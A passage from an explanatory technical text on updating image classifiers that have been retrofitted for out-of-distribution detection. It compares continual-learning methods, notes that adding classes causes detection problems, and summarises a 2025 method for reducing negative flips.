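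|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: mixes in stored old images | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% | 74.1% |
| DynamicER: adds new features at each stage | 61.7% | 67.7% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| LwF: distils from the previous model | 53.7% | 32.7% | 65.4% | 62.5% |
| iCaRL: stored images, distillation and class prototypes | 62.9% | 25.5% | 67.7% | 58.2% |

The two methods that rely on distillation lost both accuracy and detection performance. Gupta and colleagues don't isolate the cause, and these were again long training runs. A more cautious approach is to update the classifier as usual, check it, and then repeat the short fine-tuning run on a copy. To do this, the team needs to keep the outliers, settings and test sets from the first retrofit.

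With two separate models, the team can update the classifier without changing the detector, as long as the classes and the usual kinds of input stay the same. If the team adds a class, the old detector will probably still flag many of that class's images as OOD, even though they are now in-distribution.

Teams may often add classes after a retrofit, because a detector that keeps flagging the same unknown disease gives them a reason to include it. They then have to remove pictures of that disease from the outlier data before fine-tuning again.

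New classes also cause many negative flips among the old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative flip rate of 14.04% on CIFAR-100 after replacing a ResNet-18 with one trained on additional classes. Their method adds a constant to the new classes' logits during training, so that an old class's logit has to exceed them by a wider margin, and removes the constant afterwards. It also uses focal distillation from both the old model and a separate new model trained on all the classes. The method cut the rate to 9.26% on CIFAR-100, and from 9.15% to 6.09% on ImageNet-1K, with slightly lower overall error on both. Ricci and colleagues did not train with outliers, so a team that fine-tunes the resulting model for detection has to count the flips again.
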